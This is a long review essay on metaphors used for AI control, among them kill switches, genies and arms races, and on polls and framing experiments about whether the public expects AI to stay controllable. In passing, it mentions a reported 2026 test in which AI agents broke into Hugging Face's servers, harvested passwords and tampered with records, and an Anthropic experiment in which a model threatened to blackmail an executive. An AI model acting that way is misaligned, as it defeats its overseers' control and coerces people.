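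In a BBC interview published on 14 September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked whether the law should require every AI company to have a "kill switch" that outsiders could verify (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). The term comes from machinery and implies that somebody is standing by and that the machine will stop. A kill switch is a means of withdrawal, the last of the four kinds of control, and it works only on systems that a company still runs, not on copies that others have downloaded. Clark also said, "We are rolling dice with immense risks". People can decide not to throw dice but cannot steer them afterwards, so this metaphor places control before the event, while the kill switch places it after.

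President Donald Trump replied the same day. According to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". The word is a frame rather than a metaphor for AI, and it implies that nobody needs to control the danger because it is invented. In another post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’: Trump advocates for AI amid ‘doomsday’ warnings*, he said "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" In the fable, the owner cuts the goose open and destroys a steady source of gold, so the comparison presents interfering with AI as dangerous and irreversible.

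Trump's other slogan was that whoever wins AI, wins. He repeated it at the United Nations later that month with "super intelligence" in place of AI, as Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. The slogan treats AI as a prize and rests on the assumption that the winner will be able to control it, which Coxon doubted. Yet Trump was not a fatalist about AI either. His promise that "Destructive Forces" would not stop AI during his term makes sense only if politics could stop it.

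In a column from the same month, Andreas Kluth considers what would make rivals hold back. He connects Oppenheimer's two scorpions with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people would do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. Kluth explains Cold War deterrence as the restraint that players can learn when they meet repeatedly. The scorpion metaphor therefore implies a kind of control that rests on fear and takes time to develop.

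Schelling's room full of gasoline resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Either side can make the room safer by backing away, but in Kluth's AI version the matches strike themselves and build new matches. Kluth says the Cold War comparisons then fail because their players were human and the bomb was a tool, whereas an AI system might become a player itself. Even so, the column recommends a coordinated slowdown with mutual checks.

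### Whether alarm serves the industry

Critics of warnings about AI object mainly to who benefits from the fear. An essay in Prospect, a British magazine, argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. If AI is dangerous because its makers are so clever, warning about it also flatters them. Together with the idea that technical progress is inevitable, the myth implies that the public can only watch. In the essay, the linguist Emily Bender complains about whom journalists treat as experts. They believe industry figures too readily, whether optimists or prophets of doom, and ignore other critics or treat them as mere sceptics. The essay lists risks from AI such as job losses, theft of intellectual property and the companies' growing power, and raises the concern that talk of extinction distracts from them.

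Some companies had a commercial interest. Antena 3's *Un fondator Anthropic propune un buton pentru „moarte instantanee” pentru AI* reported that Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also reported that the head of the dating app Grindr accused companies of using fear to support their business plans. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning installer about climate change.

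A related criticism is that the language hides human decisions. Sinha objects to reports that called OpenAI's July 2026 test, in which the AI got into Hugging Face's servers, a "breakout" by "rogue" agents. Sinha argues that such words make software sound like a character in a drama and draw attention away from the people who designed the test and its barriers. Stone found the same problem in a European Parliament passage that described AI progress as a stream swelling into a flood, because nobody in the passage causes the flood or is responsible for it. In Stone's improved version, governments neglect a dam.

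The criticism applies better to metaphors of floods and breakouts than to Coxon, who named two companies and accused them of gambling. Such language is also hard to avoid. In Sinha's own account of the incident, agents "harvested" passwords and "tampered" with records, because it is difficult to describe what happened without making the software the subject of the verb.

A warning can be true even when it suits the speaker, as when a company that sells burglar alarms warns about burglars. Self-interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but not to reject the claim. It also explains Coxon's case poorly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic two months before receiving any right to its shares, though Coxon still had a stake in OpenAI. This supports Coxon's sincerity, but Coxon could still be wrong about AI, and Delangue's objection about expertise still stands.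 If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would also count against denials of the danger, since the people who make them may have interests too. The New Republic noted, for example, that Trump had bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in technology companies with AI projects.

### Whether the words persuade anyone

Stone and the industry's critics both go beyond the texts to make claims about how this language affects the public. Stone argues that when advocates use war language without naming a convincing enemy, people pick a foreign state, probably China, and then want their own companies to win the race. The Prospect essay says that the public has been groomed to react to AI warnings with awe, and Sinha says that metaphors distort how people understand the technology.

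Counting words cannot establish any of this, though any of it might be true. Someone who posts about war under a video of a hearing may have picked up the metaphor from a witness, or may have held that view for years. Politicians may also copy the public's language instead of shaping it. Most readers never post, so their reactions leave no text to count. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by 9 September, according to Axios, but view counts don't show whether readers believed it or whether it made them think AI could still be controlled.

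## How the public describes AI and whether it expects AI to be controlled

Unlike politicians and companies, most people leave no record of how they picture AI unless someone asks them. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 12,933 Americans for their metaphors for AI, and the most common were a tool, a brain and a search engine. Polls show more alarm than these metaphors suggest, and little confidence in the institutions that might control AI, but pollsters rarely ask whether people expect anyone to succeed in controlling it.

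### What Americans compare AI to

The researchers recruited participants between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". The researchers disabled copying and pasting and dropped 276 answers that looked too much like ones ChatGPT had written for the same question. They ended up with 11,790 usable answers. A program grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand until 20 were left. About a tenth of the answers fitted none of them.

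Tools (such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife) and brains each made up 10% of the answers. Genies and children each made up 4%, gods 1%, and thieves 0.5% (57 people).

The genie group includes wizards and fortune tellers as well as genies, and Cheng and colleagues found that people who gave these answers concentrated on abilities that seemed magical. Most of the group is therefore not evidence that Americans see AI as a wish that will go wrong. But one participant mentioned the genie in *Aladdin*, who does as he is told whatever the consequences. This is close to Norbert Wiener's worry about literal obedience. Another expected AI to end up controlling everything from behind the scenes, like the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*. A count of the group doesn't distinguish these two participants from the people who simply liked asking for something and getting it.

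In the child group of metaphors, AI is the child, whereas in Bostrom's comparison human beings are the children and AI is the bomb. Participants described AI as something that learns from those around it, and one thought it was proud of its output. Their metaphor allows for a good deal of control, because a child who is still learning can have good teachers.

In the answer closest to a metaphor of the unprepared user, a participant compared AI to giving a caveman an object that makes fire and wheels without the chance to learn for himself. The participant worried that AI would make everyone lazier and less capable. Many people share this worry. When Pew Research Center asked those who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, they most often said that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Deciding who gets AI would do little about this harm, because it comes from ordinary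 use by people who are entitled to use the technology.

Cheng and colleagues grouped the answers by image rather than by what they implied about control, so beliefs about control are scattered across the groups. One person called AI a runaway train that nobody can stop now, and another called it a golem that will inevitably destroy its creator. A third chose a bonsai tree, which needs someone to prune it and cannot grow outside its pot. The study did not measure perceived controllability, but the researchers published their data, so another team could code every answer for control.

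The wording of the task probably reduced the number of frightening answers, because asking for the best metaphor for how AI works prompts comparisons to tools like calculators more readily than to dangers like bombs. The sample also underrepresented older people and overrepresented graduates, although Cheng and colleagues call it nationally representative. Their figures show that people aged 65 or over never made up more than 2.7% of a month's participants, and about two-thirds of all participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

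### Warmth, human-likeness and trust

The researchers scored human-likeness by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would be more likely than "it" to replace "AI". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. They scored warmth with a program that compared the meaning of each answer with lists of words that people associate with friendliness or coldness. They scored competence the same way.

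The share of human-like answers rose by 34% over the period and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. The warmth scale runs from −1 to 1 and the averages stayed close to 0.1, so the 41% rise was a small change on that scale. The scoring program can also miss a warning. It scored one answer as warm even though the participant compared AI to a dog that is gentle and loving but may suddenly bite.

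Participants then rated three statements about trust: that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe and secure to use. Trust was higher among people who used AI more. The warmth and competence of a person's metaphor predicted trust almost as well as use did, and its human-likeness predicted trust more weakly. People who called AI a thief trusted it much less than others did, and people who called it a god or a brain trusted it slightly more. Calling AI a genie had no detectable link with trust.

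Age, gender, race, AI use and the date of the answer explained 12% of the differences in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%, which still left most of the differences unexplained. Trust is also a poor measure of whether people expect AI to be controlled, because someone can trust a chatbot's answers and still expect companies to lose control of more powerful systems.

The last answers date from August 2024, before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the closest later survey, *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. These answers are examples of AI, not metaphors for it, so they can't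 show whether agents have made the genie metaphor more popular.

### Fatalism in long interviews

Interviewers can find out what people mean by their answers, which is seldom clear from a one-line survey response. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) draws on 25 two-hour interviews with members of the American public about AI in policing, child welfare and health care. The researchers worked with the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues.

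The participants assumed that AI would keep gaining power, and in some cases they thought it would almost inevitably replace people. Their view depended on what they meant by intelligence. When they thought of it as stored information, computers seemed bound to outdo people. When they included feeling and creativity, replacement seemed undesirable or even absurd. One participant said that robots caring for children or the sick were as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". The same person could therefore be fatalistic about AI in diagnosis but dismiss the idea of using it in nursing.

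Participants also expressed a different kind of fatalism, about the economy in general, with AI as only the latest example. They expected the rich to buy the best AI while the poor got machines in place of human care. Conklin and colleagues warn that people who think this way see this inequality as natural and assume nothing can be done about it.

The participants were not fatalistic about the causes of harm. They blamed "bad actors" who misuse a neutral tool, and they wanted to train users, have companies look after their own products and have the government watch for wrongdoers. FrameWorks treats this belief in bad actors as an obstacle because it draws attention away from biased data and companies' incentives. But the institute wants more public regulation of AI, and someone without that aim could find the belief reasonable for some harms, such as fraud.

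The 25 interviews can show how people think about AI but not how common each way of thinking is, and they took place before ChatGPT existed. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes much the same habits of thought five years later. People still see AI as opposed to humanity and as more independent of humans than it is. They also hold several competing assumptions at once, and FrameWorks has run experiments to try to shift them.

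### Polls about control

Several polls come close to asking whether people think AI can be controlled. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* covers control in people's own lives, and Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reports a newer Pew question about medical care. Gottfried and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* and a 2026 poll by CBS News and the polling firm YouGov both cover confidence in institutions. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll on what people want from the government. For other countries, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) gives figures from a study by the accounting firm KPMG.

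| Question | Who answered | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much control do you have over whether AI is used in your life? | US adults, June 2025 | 13% a great deal or quite a bit; 30% some; 57% not too much or none | Pew Research Center |
| How much control do you have over the use of AI in your health care? | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | 53% not too much or none | Fierce Healthcare |
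| How confident are you in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly"? | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | 59% not too much or no confidence | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Will US government policy make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways? | 2,064 US adults, May 2026 | 47% probably not; 20% certainly not | CBS News |
| How important is it for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | US adults, published October 2026 | About 80% extremely or very important | Los Angeles Times |
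| Are you confident in the government's ability to regulate AI? | Adults in 17 countries, published February 2023 | Yes: UK 45%, Japan 47%, US 49%, Singapore 60%, India 70%, China 86% | Axios |

*The questions are paraphrases except where quotation marks show the pollster's words.*

People can feel that they have little personal control over AI without thinking that nobody controls it. An airline passenger, for example, has no control over the aircraft but may have great confidence in the pilot. In the 2025 Pew survey, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up six points from 2024.

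Confidence in institutions is closer to perceived controllability, and it is low. The CBS News answers are pessimistic but mostly not fatalistic, since more than twice as many people chose "probably" as "certainly". Confidence in companies, like confidence in the government, follows party lines. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, so the overall share did not change.

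People who want AI controlled also disagree about who should control it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 28% chose the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Collective efficacy, the belief that a group can achieve its goals by acting together, is hard to sustain when no institution has the support of a third of voters.

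The KPMG figures are old, but they show how much answers vary by country. People in Britain and China were judging broadly the same technology, so the 41-point gap must come largely from how they see their governments. Some respondents in China may also have hesitated to criticise theirs. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review that draws mainly on North American and European surveys, likewise found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain and the United States.

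Pollsters have asked more about whether people worry about losing control of AI than about whether they expect it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of 2,051 US adults polled in September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 62% of respondents to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that autumn saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This is also a loss of control, though it results from dependence on AI rather than from AI escaping human control.

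Two-thirds of respondents in the 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute expected someone to develop superhuman AI. That poll still has the closest thing to a question about inevitability. None of these pollsters asked directly whether people expect humanity to keep control of AI.

### Control and dread

Beliefs about control also affect how frightening a risk seems. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new they were and whether people chose to face them. "Perception of Risk", Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, reports that most of the ratings reflected two factors. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in who bears the risk. The other, called "unknown" risk, was high for hazards that seemed new, invisible,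 slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science.

These qualities explained disagreements that death counts could not. When groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first. Experts, whose judgments followed expected deaths more closely, put it twentieth. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

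AI has many of the qualities on both lists. It is new, and people often can't tell when they are dealing with it. In Pew's health survey, 46% were unsure whether anyone had used it. Slovic's work therefore predicts strong demand for regulation even if statistics show few deaths. It also predicts a large reaction to any accident that seems to reveal a loss of control, even one that does little damage. Slovic's example was the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which killed nobody at the time but had enormous costs for the industry.

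Polls show clear demand for regulation. There is little sign that familiarity has made AI seem less unknown and so less worrying. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, but the share who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from the summer of 2023 to June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

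People who dread a hazard tend to want the government to restrict it, so dread need not make them fatalistic. Slovic's pattern comes from average ratings of many hazards, so it does not prove that feeling less in control of AI would make a person dread it more. AI also covers many different hazards, and people would probably rate a chatbot that drafts letters very differently from a system that escapes its makers' control.

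### How the wording changes the answer

Poll results on AI and human extinction vary widely with the wording of the question. Axios reported that in July 2023 three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In the ABC poll of autumn 2026, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but only 14% were very concerned. Even an optimist can accept that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity, whereas "high risk" requires a judgment about likelihood. The polls also differ in date and sample, but it would be odd if alarm had fallen by half while AI became much more capable.

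Poll answers also depend on the alternatives offered. In the Fox News poll, voters had to choose between a careful approach and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. In the September CBS News poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet they also wanted development to slow down. People can sincerely hold both views, because they can hope the country will go slowly and still stay ahead. A pollster who asks about only caution or only competition will miss the other view.

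People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, but 51.7% also agreed that it would have valuable ones. A survey with only the first statement would have made Americans look more pessimistic than they are. The highest figure on control comes from California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence*, in which 88% agreed that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it. That figure has the same weakness, and the respondents were the outlet's own readers.

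Different questions can produce different trends. Pew's measure of concern has barely changed since 2023, whereas Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled, especially among young adults. Dreksler and colleagues conclude that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and they call for more high-quality surveys that ask the same questions over time.

The overall share holding a view can also stay steady while many individuals change their answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. But individuals' answers correlated at only 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people had changed their minds, and others perhaps never had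 a settled view.

### Which comes first, the metaphor or the belief

Better questions would still not show whether people's metaphors affect their trust in AI or the reverse. Cheng and colleagues found that people who call AI a thief distrust it, but an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator has good reason to do both. Participants also wrote their metaphor before they rated their trust, so writing "thief" may have lowered the rating. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that their data can't show what causes what.

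The same difficulty arises with a single person. The Los Angeles Times quoted Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator* and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He also pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night, and he worried most about people losing jobs, including his own. His sense of powerlessness may come more from the prospect of those trucks than from the film.

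## Experiments on whether metaphors change what people expect

Researchers who assign metaphors to readers at random can be confident that any reliable difference in the answers comes from the text. In experiments on AI, reading about specific dangers just once can change people's opinions, but changing only the wording has had little effect. Researchers do not yet seem to have compared descriptions of AI as a genie or a ticking bomb with a plain description of the same facts, and then asked readers whether they expect anyone to control AI.

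### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy concern crime. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports five experiments in which people read about crime in a city and proposed solutions. Some versions of the text called crime a beast and others called it a virus. The Stanford Daily reported that the beast metaphor made readers more likely to want harsher laws and more jailing, while the virus metaphor made them more likely to propose social reform. Changing a single word was enough to shift readers' proposals, and the resulting difference could be larger than the one between Democrats and Republicans.

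Readers did not realise that the metaphor had influenced them. They usually credited something more concrete in the text, such as the crime figures. A second paper by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), found that the metaphor affected people who had forgotten it just as much as people who remembered it. It had less effect on Republicans, who tended to favour enforcement anyway, than on others. If people don't notice when a metaphor influences them, asking them whether the genie metaphor has shaped their view of AI would be useless.

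Gerard Steen and colleagues questioned the effect itself. In 2014 they repeated the crime experiments with a third version of the text that contained no metaphor, and in some of the experiments they also asked for people's preferences beforehand. They found no difference between the versions. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments that again found an effect of the metaphor. The effect seems to depend on the details of the test, and the 2011 result is weak support for any general claim that metaphors govern how people think.

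Even the original result leaves open whether metaphors change how controllable people think a problem is. The participants said which remedy they preferred, but not whether they expected it to work. Someone who read the beast metaphor might prefer a hunt and still expect it to fail.

### A Pandora's box message with no box

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the Pandora's box frame, the label for messages about technology running out of control, in a survey experiment with 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Despite the frame's name, participants did not read about a box. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read that, according to some people, AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third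 group read both messages, and a fourth read neither.

The participants then rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support). The average was 2.59 after the hopeful message, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening messages was statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that either message alone changed opinion compared with no message.

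Bingaman and colleagues report a small gap of d = 0.17, meaning that the two groups' averages were 0.17 standard deviations apart. (Their printed averages and standard deviations give about 0.20, which makes little practical difference.) If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen person who read the hopeful message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages made no difference. (Because both people's scores vary, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2. Dividing 0.17 by √2 gives 0.12, and about 55% of a bell curve lies below that point.)

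A small effect on individuals can still matter in a vote. If half the public supported a proposal, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations would raise support to about 57%. That assumes everyone receives the message and the effect lasts, but this experiment measured opinions immediately afterward.

The pictures in the experiment were closer to popular metaphors than the messages were. Some participants saw Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, and a Terminator robot with the logo of Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. Others saw real household robots, everyday assistants such as Siri, or no picture. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but they seemed to strengthen a message that matched them. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful message with the everyday assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening message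 with the film villains. A random person from the first group would score higher than one from the second about 66% of the time. This comparison overstates the effect, because these were the highest and lowest of sixteen groups, and some of the gap between such extremes is due to chance.

The frightening message lists claims about what AI will do and uses none of the imagery of Pandora's box, so the experiment cannot show what a metaphor adds to such a list. The experiment also didn't measure whether people thought AI could be controlled. Opposition to AI is a poor substitute for that measure, because someone who wants a ban may well be confident that it would work.

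An earlier survey has a similar gap. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) told 2,000 US adults in June 2018 that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some participants then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a national security official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for everyone's benefit.

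Only the article with Musk made a difference, slightly reducing support for investing more in military AI. Hawking's appeal to common humanity had no detectable effect, although it described the same danger. Everyone read the words "arms race", including those who got no article, so the experiment compares arguments about a race but doesn't compare the race metaphor with another description. It measured which policies people wanted. Many wanted both to invest in military AI and to cooperate with China, and the answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

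### Human-like wording and the fear of losing control

Anthropomorphic language gives AI human traits. Critics say that words such as "thinks" and "decides" lead people to overestimate AI. The most careful test of wording, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), examined this claim with 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science.

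The researchers chose three published articles about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. They rewrote each set in two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". For the second version, they replaced verbs that people associate with humans, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, and they described the AI as a tool that people use instead of as the doer of an action.

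Each participant read seven or eight pages and had to answer at least seven of nine questions about them correctly to stay in the sample. Before and after reading, participants gave their views on who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, whether AI is good for society, and whether humans might lose control of it. The questions about losing control included whether people might one day be unable to turn advanced AI off, which is close to perceived controllability.

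The human-like wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the data for both technologies, the results on 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect of wording, and the other was inconclusive. On fear of losing control, the two wordings differed by only about 0.03 of a point on a five-point scale.

The researchers used Bayes factors to judge this, because a non-significant result in an ordinary test could mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, in this case that wording has no effect and that it has some effect of a plausible size. The factor for fear of losing control was 7.1 in favour of no effect, so the answers were about seven times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one of a plausible size. Someone who considered the two hypotheses equally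 likely beforehand should now think there is about an 88% chance that wording has no effect on this fear (7.1 divided by 8.1). Hou and colleagues treat a factor below 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible. Hou and colleagues assumed that most effects on this scale would be smaller than half a point. If the plausible effects are even smaller, the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect predict nearly the same answers, and the data can hardly distinguish them. For language models alone, the factor for fear of losing control was an inconclusive 1.9, and it fell to 1.1 when the researchers halved the assumed size. The experiment therefore counts firmly against a large effect of human-like wording on people's fear of losing control, but much less firmly against a small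 one.

Hou and colleagues had a separate group of 97 people read an explicit warning to test whether a single session could change anyone's mind at all. They cited a 2025 finding by Risa Palm and colleagues, that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI, as a reason for choosing texts about risk. The packet drew on a paper about catastrophic AI risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google and an Anthropic experiment in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an executive.

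These readers' view of AI's effect on society worsened by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of over 147,000 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32, with a Bayes factor of 37. Confidence in testing is part of perceived controllability, because testing is one way to limit the harm a technology does. The warning probably caused the fall in confidence, even though the questions about testing changed between the two rounds, because confidence rose slightly in the other four groups, which answered the same questions.

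The result on losing control is harder to interpret. The Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of no change is inconclusive. The questions changed here too, and the later ones were harder to agree with. Before reading, participants considered whether people may come to rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether people may become unable to switch it off. Agreement fell in all five groups, but it fell least among those who had read the warning, by 0.14 compared with 0.29 and 0.41 in the two groups who had read neutral articles about language models. The warning may therefore have raised people's fear of losing control, and the harder questions may have hidden the rise. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, and the differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

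The subject of the articles seems to have mattered more than their wording. Agreement fell by an average of 0.35 among people who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. This difference of 0.37 is about twelve times the difference between the human-like and the mechanical wording. People who read several pages about how Netflix suggests films apparently came away thinking that an AI nobody can switch off was less likely than they had thought before.

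### Claims that change how much control people feel

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) measured perceived control directly. The study asked 1,201 people in the United Kingdom to imagine how their country handled taxes, welfare benefits and decisions about bail. For each task, participants read one of five descriptions. In one, officials did the work, often slowly. In another, AI did it faster and more cheaply. The other three described the same faster, cheaper AI but each added a problem: the state could no longer manage without the AI, citizens could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

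Participants then rated two statements from 1 to 7: that the country is losing control over important government decisions, and that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The average score for feeling a loss of control was 4.14 when officials did the work and about 4.5 when AI did it well. It rose to between 5.36 and 5.43 when the text described one of the problems. The share of participants who scored above the midpoint went from 45% with human officials to 82% when the state depended on AI.

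Reading about one of the three problems raised the feeling of lost control by almost 0.9 standard deviations, about five times the gap between the two messages about AI in the 2020 survey. By the same calculation as before, a randomly chosen reader of one of the problems would feel less in control than a randomly chosen reader of the human version about 74% of the time.

Part of the effect probably comes from the similarity between the texts and the questions. In one description of the tax office, the most important decisions were "actually made by an anonymous machine", and participants then rated a statement about anonymous forces. Someone who accepts the imaginary scenario can hardly disagree with that statement. The texts also used figurative language, such as officials who had become a "mere rubber stamp", alongside factual claims about staff cuts and failed appeals, so it is impossible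 to tell how much the figurative language contributed.

The favourable description of AI is more informative because it contained nothing about losing control. It raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, yet people felt less in control than when officials did the work. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that this is because people find machines alien, though participants may simply have reasoned that no person makes the decision when a machine does. Under either explanation, trust in an institution can rise while people's feeling of control over it falls.

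The questions were about control over government decisions, not whether anyone can control AI as a technology. But the answers show that beliefs about control can change a lot in a few minutes, at least when people have only just learned about the scenario. So if metaphors have little effect on perceived control, it is probably not because experiments can't change such beliefs.

### Whether calling AI unlike a human reduces fatalism

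Advice for campaigners often assumes that the right description will make people less fatalistic. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates, recommends telling people explicitly that AI is different from human thinking, and says this "reduces fatalism and fear". This is plausible because people who picture AI as a being with a will of its own might think nobody can govern it. The institute also ran experiments that could have tested the claim.

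Between July 2022 and March 2023, FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 US adults in three rounds. Most participants read a short message about AI for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. In the first round, one message defined AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. Another added to this definition that "it does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Comparing these two groups would isolate the effect of distinguishing AI from human intelligence.

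The first round also included a good measure of collective efficacy, in which participants rated twelve statements about whether the government, companies or society as a whole could and would reduce bias in AI. This is narrower than fatalism about AI in general, but someone who thinks nothing can be done about AI should score low on it.

The institute has not published how the two definitions affected these answers. The four graphs in its methods supplement cover whether AI is biased, whether that bias causes harm and whether AI needs humans to function, but not collective efficacy or fatalism. Two messages about the people who build and run AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4% and 6.2% compared with the control group. That might be a step toward thinking that humans can control AI, but a person can know that engineers built a system and still expect them to lose control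 of it.

Support for the claim about fatalism comes from smaller studies. FrameWorks Institute reports that people in focus groups and interviews who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured when they read that it is not conscious. The focus groups had 36 participants, and the two rounds of interviews had 50 each. A pilot survey of 250 people found that such definitions reduced the belief that AI is conscious, but none of its nine questions covered fatalism. People in a group discussion may also go along with a reassuring statement from the organisers, which is one reason to run a survey with a control group.

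The published data therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim. The experiment by Hou and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because removing human-like language did not make people less afraid of losing control. But the experiment only replaced some words. It did not tell readers that AI lacks a mind, and a direct statement may have more effect. Even if such a statement reassures people, the reassurance may not be justified, because something without a mind can still be impossible to control, like the broom that the apprentice can't stop in Goethe's poem.

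### Separating the wording from the content

A message can change people's minds through its claims or its wording, and the AI experiments have mostly tested claims. Telling people that AI could end humanity gives them something new to believe, whether or not the message uses a metaphor such as a box. For example, in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 participants a positive message about AI and the environment, which made them more optimistic about AI's environmental impact and less supportive of regulation. This was an effect of content, and the same information in duller language might have worked as well.

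| Experiment | What differed between the texts | Closest measure of expected control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky | The metaphor for crime | None; preferred remedies | More support for jail after "beast", for reform after "virus" |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Claims about benefits or dangers | None; support for AI | Small gap between opposite messages |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Arguments about an arms race | None; preferred policies | One of three articles had a slight effect |
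| Wuttke and colleagues | Who makes decisions, and what goes wrong | Control over government decisions | Large rise in the feeling of lost control |
| FrameWorks Institute | Definitions, metaphors, values and claims | Whether people can reduce bias in AI | Not in the published graphs |
| Hou and colleagues, neutral texts | Human-like or mechanical wording | Fear of losing control of AI | Little or no effect |
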